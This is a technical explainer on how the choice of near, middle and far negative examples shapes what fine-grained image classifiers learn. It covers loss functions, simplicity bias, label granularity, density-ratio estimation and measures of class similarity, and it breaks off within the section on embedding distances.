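# Choosing negative examples by visual similarity: effects on fine-grained image classification

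## What are negative examples, and what makes classification fine-grained?

An image classifier is a program that takes in a photograph and returns a label, or a score for each of several labels. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn what a class looks like from examples. To train one to recognise a class, called the target class, its builders collect photographs that show the class (positives) and photographs that do not (negatives). An algorithm then adjusts the network's internal numbers until its scores separate the two sets. A feature is any property of the image that the network can use to separate them, such as a colour, an outline or a patch of background.

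A network can lower its training error by using any feature that separates the positives from the negatives, whether or not that feature defines the class. What it learns about a class therefore depends partly on the negatives.

In a hypothetical example, a conservation group wants to find one species of water bird in photographs from a lake. The bird is grey-brown, floats low in the water and has a small dark mark on its bill. A second species on the same lake has the same size, plumage and posture, but a plain bill.

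The group could take its negatives from random photographs of kitchens, cars or mountains. These are far negatives, which share little of the target's appearance. Photographs of other birds, such as herons and sparrows, are middle negatives. Photographs of the plain-billed species are near negatives, because they look almost the same as the target. A network can reject a kitchen by checking for water or anything bird-shaped, and a heron by the length of its neck. It needs the mark only to reject the plain-billed species. Similarity comes in degrees, so the borders between far, middle and near are a matter of choice.

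### Fine-grained classes

The plain-billed species makes the group's problem fine-grained. *Fine-Grained Image Analysis with Deep Learning* (Wei, Song and colleagues, 2021) defines a fine-grained task as one whose classes are all subordinate categories of one broader category, such as species of bird or models of car. Telling a dog from a bird is generic classification, while telling a Siberian husky from an Alaskan malamute is fine-grained and depends on details such as the ears, nose or tail. Most negatives in a fine-grained task are therefore at least middle negatives, because the wrong classes in a bird task, for example, are all other birds.

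Fine-grained classification is difficult because classes differ only slightly from each other, while photographs within one class differ a great deal. Wei and colleagues illustrate both problems with four species of tern, a slender seabird, each photographed in several poses. Two pictures of one species, perched and in flight, can look less alike than two pictures of different species on the same perch. In the lake example, a marked bird that turns its head away hides the only feature that identifies it. In generic classification, differences are large between classes and small within them.

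The standard test sets are not large. CUB-200-2011, which most researchers in the field use for comparison, has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, or about 59 per species. Stanford Dogs has 20,580 photographs of 120 breeds. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026) keeps essentially the same definition of the task and lists medical diagnosis and food safety among its uses.

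General-purpose models have not solved the problem. In *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested large vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, on 1.01 million questions about 280,000 images from 13 fine-grained datasets. The models still lagged behind those built for fine-grained tasks. Part of that gap comes from reasoning, since the models were relatively good at perceiving visual appearance but weaker at inferring the right category from it. A better choice of negative images may therefore do little for a model that sees a distinguishing mark but does not know which species has it.

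### Three training losses

The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network currently is. The training algorithm changes the network in small steps to reduce it.

Binary cross-entropy fits a yes-or-no question. The network returns a probability $q$ that the photograph shows the target, and the label $y$ is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative:

$$L = -\left[\,y \log q + (1-y)\log(1-q)\,\right]$$

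For a negative example, only the second term of the loss remains. An image of a kitchen that gets a probability of 0.01 adds about 0.01 to the loss, while one of a plain-billed bird that gets 0.9 adds about 2.3, roughly 230 times as much.

The triplet loss works with distances instead of probabilities. The network turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that one can treat as a point in space, so that distance can stand for dissimilarity. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, used this loss at Google to train a face-recognition system. Each training item consists of an anchor $x_a$ (a photograph of some person), a positive $x_p$ (another photograph of the same person) and a negative $x_n$ (a photograph of someone else). With $f(x)$ for the embedding of an image and $\alpha$ for a fixed margin, the loss is

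$$L = \max\left(0,\; \|f(x_a)-f(x_p)\|^2 - \|f(x_a)-f(x_n)\|^2 + \alpha\right)$$

The loss is zero when the negative is farther from the anchor than the positive by at least the margin. Schroff and colleagues set the margin to 0.2 and gave every embedding a length of 1, so squared distances run from 0 to 4. Suppose two photographs of the marked bird lie at a squared distance of 0.5. If the negative is a kitchen at 1.8, then 0.5 − 1.8 + 0.2 is below zero, so the loss is zero and the network learns nothing from this triplet. If the negative is a plain-billed bird at 0.6, the loss is 0.1, and training will move that bird away from the anchor or move the two marked birds closer together. Triplets like the kitchen one only slow training down, so Schroff and colleagues had their system search for harder ones.

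InfoNCE, the usual contrastive loss, compares an anchor with one positive and many negatives at once. van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced it for learning from data without labels. There the positive is a related piece of the same recording or image, and the negatives are samples drawn at random. The common form today, which *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) sets out, adds a temperature $\tau$ that the 2018 formula did not have. For one anchor it is

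$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s_0/\tau}}{e^{s_0/\tau} + e^{s_1/\tau} + \dots + e^{s_K/\tau}}$$

Here $s_0$ is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the anchor and the positive, and $s_1$ to $s_K$ are the cosine similarities between the anchor and each of the $K$ negatives. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. The fraction is the positive's share of the total, and the loss shrinks as that share grows.

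The temperature sets how much more weight similar negatives get than dissimilar ones. If a plain-billed bird has a similarity of 0.8 to the anchor and a kitchen has 0.1, then at a temperature of 1 the bird's term in the sum is about twice the kitchen's. At 0.1 it is about 1,100 times the kitchen's, so the kitchen has almost no effect. Contrastive training seems to suit fine-grained work. Yu and colleagues found that it produced visual features that separated fine-grained classes better than features from training methods based on generating or reconstructing data.

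Ordinary classifiers also train on negatives, even when nobody has collected any specifically. Van den Oord and colleagues point out that InfoNCE is the categorical cross-entropy of identifying the positive correctly, and categorical cross-entropy is the standard loss for a classifier with many classes. The probabilities such a classifier gives the classes add up to 1, so raising one lowers the others. Each photograph is therefore a positive for its own class and a negative for every other. A network trained on CUB-200-2011 has 199 other species as negatives for each species it learns, and the choice of species for the dataset determined how near those negatives are. ImageNet, a large general dataset, contains many dog breeds alongside household objects, so each breed has both near and far negatives.

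### Near is not the same as hard

In all of these losses, how much a negative counts depends on the network's current output, not on how the photograph looks to a person. A negative is near if it looks like the target, and hard if the current model scores it as close to the target. Schroff and colleagues define the hardest negative for an anchor as the one at the smallest distance in the current embedding, so a different image can become the hardest after each round of training.

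Near negatives tend to be hard. In *Elusive Images*, Anderson, Gwilliam and colleagues measured how much trained models confuse pairs of species in CUB-200-2011. For photographs of two species, they recorded the probabilities that the models gave to each of the two names, then compared the resulting distributions using a symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is low when the models confuse the pair. The divergence was 0.52 for the Common Tern and Forster's Tern, which look very much alike, and 35.91 for the Common Tern and the American Pipit, a small brown songbird.

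The lake example shows that a near negative is not always hard, and a far one is not always easy. Early in training, a network may have learned little more than "low dark shape on water". It then gives a floating log a high score, which makes the log a hard negative even though it is a far one. Much later, after training on many plain-billed birds, the network may have learned to use the bill. It then gives a plain-billed bird a score close to zero, so the bird is now an easy negative, although it is still a near one.

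Real photographs can also be hard to classify for reasons other than resemblance between species. Anderson and colleagues show a picture of a Pomarine Jaeger, a seabird, that every model they tried assigned to a wrong species. Among the other causes they list for such failures are poses that are rare in the training data, such as flight. The picture is a hard negative for each species the models wrongly named, and an unfamiliar pose may have contributed as much as resemblance. They also note that one method, trained twice from different random starting points, can give different answers for the same image, so the image can be hard for one copy of the model and easy for the other.

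A negative can also be hard because it is mislabelled. If a photograph of the marked bird ends up among the negatives, a good network will correctly score it as very close to the target. Schroff and colleagues warned that mislabelled and badly photographed faces would dominate the hardest examples found by searching a whole training set.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not define the class. If every photograph of the marked bird shows open water and the negatives show dry land, water is a shortcut, and a network that relies on it will miss a marked bird standing on a jetty.

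An early measurement of how negatives affect what a network learns comes from speech. Van den Oord and colleagues trained a network with InfoNCE on recordings of 251 speakers, then tested how well a simple classifier could use the network's output to identify which of 41 speech sounds was being spoken. Accuracy was 57.3% when negatives came from other recordings by a mixture of speakers, and 64.6% when they came from other recordings by the same speaker. The likely reason is that a network can identify a negative by its different voice, whatever sound it contains, but can't do this when the speaker is the same. Consistent with this explanation, the gap shrank to about one point (64.6% for mixed speakers, 65.5% for the same speaker) when negatives could also come from the recording being processed, where the voice is always the same.

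### Winston's near miss

The idea that a well-chosen negative carries more information than a random one is older than any of these losses. Patrick Winston developed it in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples* (1970). His program learned concepts from scenes of children's building blocks. A teacher showed it examples of the concept and "near misses", which are non-examples that differ only slightly from an example. Minsky and Papert (1971) describe the lesson that taught it what an arch is in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*.

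1. The teacher shows two upright blocks with a third lying across them and labels the scene an arch. The program stores a description of it as a network of objects and relations: this block supports that one, and so on. It has no means yet of telling which relations matter.
2. The teacher pushes the uprights together, so that no gap remains. The program compares the new scene with the descriptions in its memory, finds the arch most similar, and tentatively calls the scene an arch. The teacher says that it is not one. What has changed is that the uprights touch, so the program marks contact between them as forbidden.
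3. In the next scene the uprights no longer support the top block. This is not an arch either, and the program marks support as required.
4. The last scene has a wedge on top in place of a brick, and the teacher accepts it as an arch. The program looks for the smallest class in its memory that contains both bricks and wedges, finds "prism", and loosens its description to match.

By the end, the program describes an arch as a prism resting on two upright blocks that do not touch. In *Lecture 15* of a later MIT course, Winston took the two near misses in the opposite order and drew the general rule that examples always widen the description and near misses always narrow it. More arches alone could not have taught this program that the uprights must stand apart.

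The method requires a negative example that differs only slightly from the concept. A heap of bricks is not an arch, but it differs from one in so many relations that the program could not have determined which to forbid. Someone therefore had to choose the scenes carefully. *Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses* (2015) notes that the teacher had to label the near misses and know how the program represented the concept internally, and that Winston tested the system only on scenes of blocks. Minsky and Papert add that showing examples in the wrong order could permanently mislead the program.

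The plain-billed bird is a near miss for the marked one, but a photograph does not come with a list of relations. Two pictures from the lake also differ in light, angle and wave pattern, and a neural network can learn which difference matters only because that difference recurs over many pictures while the others vary. The closest photographic equivalent of Winston's second scene is a matched negative, which resembles the positives in everything except the defining feature. An example could be a photograph of the marked bird with the mark painted out.

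## How do the negatives decide which features a classifier learns?

Winston's program compared one scene with another, whereas a neural network compares how often each feature occurs in two collections of photographs. A short derivation shows how the negatives determine the weight of every feature for a classifier with unlimited data and perfect training. Real training falls short of that ideal, usually because the classifier learns only the simplest features that separate the two collections.

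### What the best possible classifier computes

Let $p(x\mid T)$ be the probability density of a photograph $x$ among images of the target, $p(x\mid N)$ its density among the negatives, and $\pi$ the share of positives in the training set. Under binary cross-entropy, a photograph that gets the probability $q$ adds on average

$$-\pi\,p(x\mid T)\log q-(1-\pi)\,p(x\mid N)\log(1-q)$$

to the loss. At the best $q$, the derivative of this expression is zero:

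$$\frac{\pi\,p(x\mid T)}{q}=\frac{(1-\pi)\,p(x\mid N)}{1-q}$$

Rearranging and taking logarithms gives

$$z=\log\frac{q}{1-q}=\log p(x\mid T)-\log p(x\mid N)+\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Here $z$ is the logit, the network's raw score before the function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns it into a probability. The last term is the log prior odds, which is zero when the training set has equal numbers of positives and negatives. Gutmann, Kleinegesse and Rhodes (2022), in *Statistical applications of contrastive learning*, build several statistical methods on this result and point out that it requires only samples from the two sets, not a formula for either density. *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman-Riesz regression* (2025) derives the same link between density ratios and a classifier's odds from Bayes' theorem.

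If the features of an image are independent within each set, the difference of the two log densities is a sum with one term per feature. The term for a feature $f$ is $\log\,[p(f\mid T)/p(f\mid N)]$. A feature that is equally common in both sets contributes $\log 1 = 0$, however typical of the target it is. For example, water gets no weight if it appears in every target image and every negative.

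### The bird example in numbers

Suppose the classifier for the lake has three detectors: one for water, one for a bird shape and one for the dark mark on the bill. They fire with these chances:

| Photographs | Water | Bird shape | Bill mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target (marked bird) | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Near negatives (plain-billed bird) | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.1 |
| Far negatives (random photos) | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

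The mark detector fires on half of the random photos because many of them contain a small dark spot. There are equal numbers of positives and negatives.

With far negatives only, take a plain-billed bird on water, for which the mark detector stays silent. The odds that it is the target are

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{0.95}{0.05}\times\frac{0.1}{0.5}=9\times 19\times 0.2=34.2$$

and 34.2/35.2 is 97%. The missing mark does count against the bird, since it divides the odds by five, but water and bird shape have already multiplied them by 171.

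With near negatives only, the ratios for water and bird shape are both 1, so only the mark affects the classifier's output. When the mark is detected, the odds are 0.9/0.1 = 9. A kitchen photo in which the mark detector fires by chance therefore gets a probability of 90%, although it contains neither water nor a bird.

With half of each, the density of the negatives is the average of the near and far densities. For the plain-billed bird on water:

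- target: 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.0855
- near: 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.7695
- far: 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0025

The average of the last two is 0.386, so the probability is 0.0855/(0.0855 + 0.386), or 18%. For the kitchen photo the densities are 0.0045, 0.0005 and 0.4275, which gives 0.0045/(0.0045 + 0.214), or 2%. For a marked bird on water they are 0.7695, 0.0855 and 0.0025, which gives 0.7695/(0.7695 + 0.044), or 95%. All nine results:

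| Negatives in training | Marked bird on water | Plain-billed bird on water | Random photo, mark detector fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far only | 99.7% | 97% | 1% |
| Near only | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Half of each | 95% | 18% | 2% |

The mixture avoids both large errors, with a small drawback. The plain-billed bird scores 18% rather than 10% because only half of the negatives now look like it.

The mixture also requires a more complicated rule. The presence of the mark changes the logit by about 4.4 on an image with water and a bird shape, but by only about 2.2 on an image with neither. A network with hidden layers can reproduce this exactly, but a classifier that adds up one fixed weight per feature cannot.

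Srivastava, Han and colleagues (2023) prove in *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* that, in an optimal classifier with many classes, the difference between the outputs for classes $i$ and $j$ equals $\log\,[p_i(x)/p_j(x)]$. (They define the outputs so that the class frequencies drop out.) The difference between the outputs for two species of tern therefore depends only on those two species, and adding a class of lorries would not change it. If the other classes do affect how a network separates two look-alikes in practice, the effect must come from limited data and from the way training proceeds.

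### Which negatives drive the updates

For a single negative, binary cross-entropy is $-\log(1-\sigma(z))$. Its derivative with respect to the logit $z$ is $\sigma(z)$, the probability the network currently assigns to the negative being the target. Training therefore lowers each negative's logit in proportion to that probability. The derivative is 0.982 for a look-alike with a logit of +4 and 0.018 for a kitchen with a logit of −4, a ratio of $e^4$, or about 55.

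Large numbers of far negatives can outweigh a look-alike for a while. If the training set holds a thousand kitchens for every look-alike, kitchens scoring −4 exert a combined push of 18, against less than 1 for the look-alike. Once training has lowered their scores to −8, their combined push is about 0.3, and the look-alike's is about three times as large.

The factor $\sigma(z)$ sets only the size of the push. Which features change depends on the positives, which push in the opposite direction. The network could lower the look-alike's score by giving less weight to water, but that would also lower the marked birds' scores and raise their loss. Giving more weight to the mark lowers the look-alike's score without lowering theirs. Over many steps, the pushes on shared features largely cancel, while those on the mark add up. A mislabelled negative at +4 is pushed just as strongly, but in the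 wrong direction.

Without look-alikes in the training set, this pressure never arises. Once the marked birds all score +5 and the far negatives all score −5, no example exerts a push of more than 0.007. Learning then almost stops, even if the network hasn't learned to detect the mark.

### Simplicity bias

By that point, a network has usually learned whatever was simplest, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested it on artificial data in which several features predicted the label equally well but differed in complexity. They measured a feature's complexity by the number of linear pieces a classifier needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. When they randomised the simplest feature, the networks' performance fell to chance. When they randomised all the complex features instead,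 performance stayed perfect. Adding more complex features did not help.

Another of their datasets joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, always a zero with a car or a one with a truck. The networks' answers depended entirely on the digit. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), however, treats the top-ranked spectral components of a trained network as the network's most important features, and by that measure finds that networks generally do use the photograph. Simplicity bias may therefore be less absolute than the 2020 experiments suggested, at least in a network's internal features.

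It also occurs with natural textures. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that networks learn from a few low-frequency components (broad patterns of light and dark), although the many high-frequency ones (fine detail) predict the label better. A bill mark is this kind of fine detail. The paper draws on two explanations from earlier work. First, in a one-layer network, the gradient for a simple feature grows steadily while the gradient for a complex one fluctuates. Second, simple solutions fill far more of the space of possible weights, so even methods that don't use gradients tend to find them.

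The training algorithm also affects which features a classifier learns. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) presents a theory of deep linear networks, which are simplified models without the nonlinear steps of real ones. In these networks, ordinary gradient descent learns the components of the solution one at a time, starting with the strongest. Spectral gradient descent, the idealised form of a newer optimiser called Muon, learns them all at once and at the same speed. This removes this kind of simplicity bias, but according to the paper, the faster learning may come with more reliance on spurious features.

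#### When a complex feature pays for itself

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn the tendency into a prediction. They treat a network as a device for compressing the training labels. A candidate model $p$ then has a total cost, in bits, of

$$L(p)+N\cdot D(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the cost of describing the model, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per label that its imperfect predictions cost. They estimate $L(p)$ from how quickly a network learns the feature, so a simple feature is one that takes few examples to learn. A network should switch from a simple feature to a more complex and more accurate one when

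$$N\,(D_{\text{simple}}-D_{\text{complex}})>L_{\text{complex}}-L_{\text{simple}}$$

The choice of negatives affects the bracket on the left. In the bird example, adding the mark to a classifier that already uses water and bird shape saves about 0.02 bits per image if all negatives are far, 0.35 if half are far and half are near, and 0.53 if all are near. If learning the mark took an extra 1,000 bits, the total saving would exceed that after about 47,000 images with far negatives, 2,900 with the mixture and 1,900 with near negatives. The mark is still useful with far negatives, but it saves so little per image that a training set of ordinary size may be too small to justify learning it.

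Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of digits. The label depended on whether the digit was small or large, and colour and a small watermark served as unreliable cues. They trained networks on datasets of different sizes and recorded where the networks switched from one cue to another. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

More data did not always help, because with enough of it the networks switched from using the digit's shape to using the watermark, which was harder to learn but predicted the training labels better. The theory assumes that each candidate model uses a separate set of features, while real networks mix features and switch between them gradually.

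#### Broad classes first

Networks that train on many classes show the same order of learning. In *Hypernym Bias*, Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) trained standard networks on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), they checked whether the predicted class was at least in the right broad group. The three groups were artefacts (522 classes), animals (398) and everything else (80). For comparison, they sorted the classes at random into three groups of the same sizes.

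ResNet-50, a widely used network, reached 95% of its final accuracy after 6 epochs on the real groups and after 64 epochs on the random groups. Its final accuracy was 97.7% on the real groups and 87.6% on the random groups. Accuracy on the 1,000 individual classes was 79%. Three other networks showed the same pattern, as did smaller tests on another image dataset and on text.

Malashin and colleagues suggest that classes within a broad group share features, so the neurons that detect those features fire more often and train faster. They tested two other explanations and found no support for either. The early layers of the network were not enough to recognise the broad groups, and recognising them depended no less on fine image detail during the first phase of training.

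A network can tell far negatives from positives using only the distinctions it learns in its first few epochs. Near negatives keep the loss high after that, so training continues long enough for the network to learn fine differences.

### How finer labels supply near negatives

Splitting a class into subclasses can create near negatives without adding images. In a dataset with only the labels "cat" and "dog", a Persian and a Siamese are both positives for "cat", but they become near negatives for each other when each breed has its own label. Research on label granularity, meaning how finely the labels divide the images, therefore tests the effect of near negatives on the same images.

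In *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity*, Hong, Cui and colleagues (2023) pretrained copies of a vision transformer (a common type of image network) on the same images from ImageNet21k, a large dataset with a hierarchy of labels. Each copy learned labels from a different level of the hierarchy. They then trained each copy further on the standard 1,000 ImageNet classes and measured its accuracy on them.

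| Labels in pretraining | Accuracy on the 1,000 classes |
|---|---|
| 21,843 | 82.51% |
| 5,995 | 81.28% |
| 2,281 | 80.26% |
| 519 | 77.53% |
| 160 | 75.53% |
| 38 | 72.75% |

A network trained only on the 1,000 classes reached 77.91%, so pretraining on about ten times as many images with 519 labels or fewer was worse than no pretraining.

#### The theory and its assumptions

Hong, Cui and colleagues (2024) offer a mathematical explanation in *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* Their model has two broad classes, each with $k$ subclasses. Each image is made of patches, some containing a feature common to the broad class, some containing a feature of the subclass, and the rest containing noise. Hard images lack the common feature and contain distracting patterns, as in a close-up of a cat's fur that leaves out the ears. At test time, the classifier always has to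 name the broad class.

With coarse labels, the network's training loss falls almost to zero and it makes almost no errors on easy images. On hard images its error rate stays above a fixed level, however long training runs within practical limits (a number of steps polynomial in the size of the patches). With fine labels, the error rate becomes small on both kinds. The proof follows the neurons that detect each feature:

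1. At the start, the network responds about equally to common and subclass features.
2. Under coarse labels, the common feature occurs in every training image of the class and each subclass feature in only about one in $k$. The detectors for the common feature therefore grow about $k$ times as fast.
3. Once the response to the common feature is strong enough, the loss is close to zero and growth almost stops. By then the response to each subclass feature is about $k$ times weaker, too weak to be of use.
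4. Under fine labels, each subclass has its own output. Among the images of that subclass, the common feature and the subclass feature are equally frequent, so their detectors grow at similar speeds.

The second and third steps make the earlier argument about far negatives precise. Once a feature solves the task, training no longer pushes the classifier to learn another. A related problem in contrastive training is called feature suppression.

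The proof makes strong assumptions: a two-layer network, completely uncorrelated and equally strong features, labels without errors, and only easy training images. The number of subclasses must also be neither very small nor extremely large. Hong and colleagues say they present the effect in exaggerated form. Their theorems concern hard images of a broad class rather than telling one subclass from another, so they apply only indirectly to look-alikes.

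The 2024 paper also shows where finer labels stop helping. Hong and colleagues pretrained networks on various subdivisions of 11 broad groups in iNaturalist 2021, a dataset of plants, animals and other organisms, and then tested them on the 11 groups. Errors fell as the number of subclasses grew to about a thousand, then rose again. Giving every image its own label produced a very high error. Random splits did worst among the alternative subdivisions, because nothing visible distinguishes their subclasses.

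### Related classes or more classes

Adding classes to a dataset adds negatives, and most of those in a general collection are far ones. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream*, examined which added classes improve a network's features. Their theory describes a two-layer network after a single step of gradient descent with a squared-error loss. After that step, the network's features consist mainly of a random part left over from initialisation and a trained part. For two classes $i$ and $j$, the trained part depends on a new image only through its product with

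$$\beta_{ij}=\frac{1}{n}\Big(\sum_{x\in i}x-\sum_{x\in j}x\Big)$$

where $n$ is the number of training images. With equally large classes, this direction is proportional to the average image of one class minus the average image of the other. Whatever the two averages share cancels, just as shared features dropped out of the log-ratio. If two new images have the same product with $\beta_{ij}$, the trained part cannot tell them apart.

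In the bird example, the classifier's input is the output of three detectors, for water, bird shape and mark. The target's average minus the negatives' average is (0.8, 0.9, 0.4) with far negatives and (0, 0, 0.8) with near negatives. A marked bird and a plain-billed bird on the same water differ only in the mark value, so using near negatives separates them twice as far.

According to the theory, similarity can also do harm when the network has to separate two classes that were not in its training data. Greater similarity to the training classes moves the two further apart if they fall on opposite sides of a learned boundary, but closer together if they fall on the same side.

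Yoo and colleagues then trained full-sized networks on photographs of cars, birds, products or clothing. They measured how well images of unseen classes clustered using Recall@1, the share of images whose nearest neighbour in the embedding belongs to the same class. Unseen classes clustered better when the training classes came from the same domain, a trend that held in 29 of 32 experiments.

In another experiment, they enlarged each training set with either the related ImageNet classes (vehicles for cars, for instance) or all of ImageNet. For cars and birds, the related classes improved the results of networks that started from random weights. Adding all of ImageNet, with its hundreds of unrelated classes, had no clear advantage over adding the related classes alone.

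This agrees with the gradient argument, but Recall@1 does not measure how accurately a classifier recognises one target among negatives. The far classes might still have helped such a classifier reject kitchens, but the experiment did not test this. Yoo and colleagues leave a theory covering many training steps, more layers and the usual softmax loss to future work, although some of their experiments with deeper networks and longer training followed the same trend.

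### Why intermediate grades can help

Middle negatives may be useful even if a classifier learns little from far negatives and a great deal from near ones. An argument for them comes from statistics, where researchers train classifiers to estimate the ratio of two densities. Gutmann and colleagues explain that this is difficult when the two sets are very different, because many boundaries separate them almost equally well. The loss is then nearly flat around its minimum, and a limited sample is not enough to determine which boundary is right.

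Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this the density-chasm problem. They measure the gap between densities $p$ and $q$ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log\,[p(x)/q(x)]$ over samples from $p$. In their experiments, estimates became unreliable when the gap exceeded about 20 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. In the three-detector example, the gap between target and far negatives is only about 4.8 nats. For data with many dimensions, such as photographs, it can easily reach hundreds of nats.

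Their solution places intermediate datasets, which they call waymarks, between the two extremes and splits the ratio into a product:

$$\frac{p_0(x)}{p_m(x)}=\frac{p_0(x)}{p_1(x)}\times\frac{p_1(x)}{p_2(x)}\times\dots\times\frac{p_{m-1}(x)}{p_m(x)}$$

Each classifier learns one factor by telling two neighbouring datasets apart. Because these datasets are similar, the classifier needs an accurate boundary to separate them. Multiplying the factors gives the original ratio.

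In the bird example, the near negatives can serve as an intermediate class between the target and the random photos, which are the far negatives. A classifier that separates the target from near negatives learns only the mark, whose presence multiplies the odds of the target by 0.9/0.1 = 9. A classifier that separates near from far negatives learns mostly water and bird shape, and the mark's presence multiplies the odds of a near negative by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The product of these two factors is 1.8, the same as the factor from comparing the target directly with far negatives (0.9/0.5).

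In one experiment, a one-dimensional problem with two very different bell curves, telescoping was more accurate with 100 samples than a single classifier with 100,000. In another, networks were trained on pairs of grids of handwritten characters, and a simple classifier then used the learned features to predict each character's place in its alphabet. As the grids grew from four characters to nine, the accuracy of methods based on a single ratio dropped by 20 to 60%, while the accuracy of telescoping dropped by about 3% and stayed above 97%.

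However, the method does not change what the ideal classifier computes. The exact ratio of target to far negatives gives the plain-billed bird 97%, whether one classifier estimates the ratio or ten do. To reject that bird, a system must either use the target-against-near factor on its own or include near negatives in its training set. The argument for intermediate grades is that they let the system learn accurate boundaries from a limited number of photographs.

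Srivastava and colleagues found a weakness in the method. Each classifier in the chain trains only on its two neighbouring datasets, but the combined estimate applies every classifier to the same image, so one trained to tell herons from kitchens has to score a grebe. In a test with two well-separated bell curves and three waymarks, every classifier was accurate on its own training data, yet the combined estimate was badly wrong. Rhodes and colleagues had noticed the mismatch but saw no harm from it in their experiments, perhaps because their classifiers shared most of their weights.

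To remedy this, Srivastava and colleagues propose a single classifier with a separate class for each dataset, including the intermediate ones. It trains on all of them, and the difference between any two of its outputs gives the corresponding log-ratio. In the lake example, plain-billed birds, other birds and random photos would each get their own label, instead of one label for all non-targets.

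Later work still uses intermediate steps. *A Minimum Variance Path Principle for Accurate and Stable Score-Based Density Ratio* (2026) uses one of the methods that replace separate waymarks with a continuous path, and it cites a proof that even basic paths reduce the error compared with no path. *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* (2026) notes that the mismatch between training and use persists, because some intermediate estimates are still applied to data unlike their training data.

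It is uncertain how far the argument applies to collections of photographs. Rhodes and colleagues constructed their waymarks by blending two samples or swapping parts between them, so they could make each step as small as they liked. Photographers can't produce intermediate images at chosen distances in this way. Herons and sparrows fall somewhere between a grebe and a kitchen, but the steps may be uneven and neighbouring grades may not overlap.

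## How is visual similarity graded, and how is a graded set of negatives built?

Researchers have to measure how alike classes are to know whether, for example, herons fill the gap between grebes and kitchens. They use four kinds of measurement: distance in a taxonomy, distance between embeddings, a classifier's confusions, and human judgement. All four would rank a duck as closer to a grebe than a lorry is. But they often disagree about which negatives are nearest, and a fine-grained classifier depends on that end of the ranking.

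### Distance in a taxonomy

A taxonomy is a tree of categories. WordNet, a database of English words, arranges nouns in such a tree, from "entity" at the top down to kinds as specific as "golden retriever". Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025), in *Semantic Depth Matters*, measure how related two classes are by the depth of their least common subsumer (LCS), the most specific category that contains both:

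$$d(c_1,c_2)=\text{depth}(\text{LCS}(c_1,c_2))$$

In WordNet, a golden retriever sits at depth 18 and a garbage truck at depth 12. Their paths separate after "whole", at depth 4. The paths of the retriever and a coral reef (depth 8) separate after "object", at depth 3. Wu–Palmer similarity, a common refinement, is twice the depth of the last shared node, divided by the sum of the two classes' depths. This gives 8/30 = 0.27 for the retriever and the truck, and 6/26 = 0.23 for the retriever and the reef.

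Species can be graded in the same way using the taxonomic tree, by counting the ranks (genus, family, order) up to the first one that two species share. This takes little work and needs no photographs, but it measures relatedness rather than visual similarity.

Suppose the marked bird on the lake is a grebe. A set of negatives chosen by kinship would include the flamingo before the loon. Flamingos are the closest living relatives of grebes, according to *The First Occurrence in the Fossil Record of an Aquatic Avian Twig-Nest*, but they are long-legged filter feeders, while grebes are divers. Loons look and behave much more like grebes. Both swim with their feet and have legs set far back on the body, and ornithologists once thought they were each other's closest relatives. Genetic evidence separated them, and *Avian phenotypic convergence is subject to low genetic constraints* places loons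 closer to cormorants.

Sun (2026), in *Quantifying Avian Morphological Evolution through Deep Representation Learning*, shows how often this happens across all birds. Sun trained a network to recognise more than 10,000 species, grouped the species by visual similarity, and looked for branches in which more than 85% of the species belonged to one family or order. Within those branches, 474 species belonged to a different family from the majority and 533 to a different order, each about 5% of bird species. For example, tinamous were placed deep among the landfowl, and swallows next to swifts.

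Close relatives can also look very different. The vangas of Madagascar are one family of 39 species, some of which resemble shrikes, some flycatchers and some finches. The cotingas include the brightly coloured cocks-of-the-rock and the dull pihas.

### Distance between embeddings

For two photographs, the usual measure is the cosine similarity of their embeddings. For two classes, one can average the embeddings of each class and compare the averages, or use the last layer of a trained classifier. That layer holds one list of weights $w_c$ for each class, and the class gets a high score when the image's embedding points in the direction of $w_c$. The similarity of classes $i$ and $j$ is then

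$$\cos(w_i,w_j)=\frac{w_i\cdot w_j}{\|w_i\|\,\|w_j\|}$$

Sun used this measure and found an average angle of about 90 degrees between two bird species, but about 69 degrees within a family or order. The network had learned species names but not families, so kinship is a reasonable first guess at visual similarity, even with the exceptions above.

A single network's distances depend partly on its design. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, therefore combined ten classifiers trained on ImageNet. With $d^{(m)}_{ij}=1-\cos(w_i,w_j)$ for model $m$, and $\mu_m$ and $\sigma_m$ for the mean and spread of that model's distances, their consensus distance is

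$$D_{ij}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10}\frac{d^{(m)}_{ij}-\mu_m}{\sigma_m}$$

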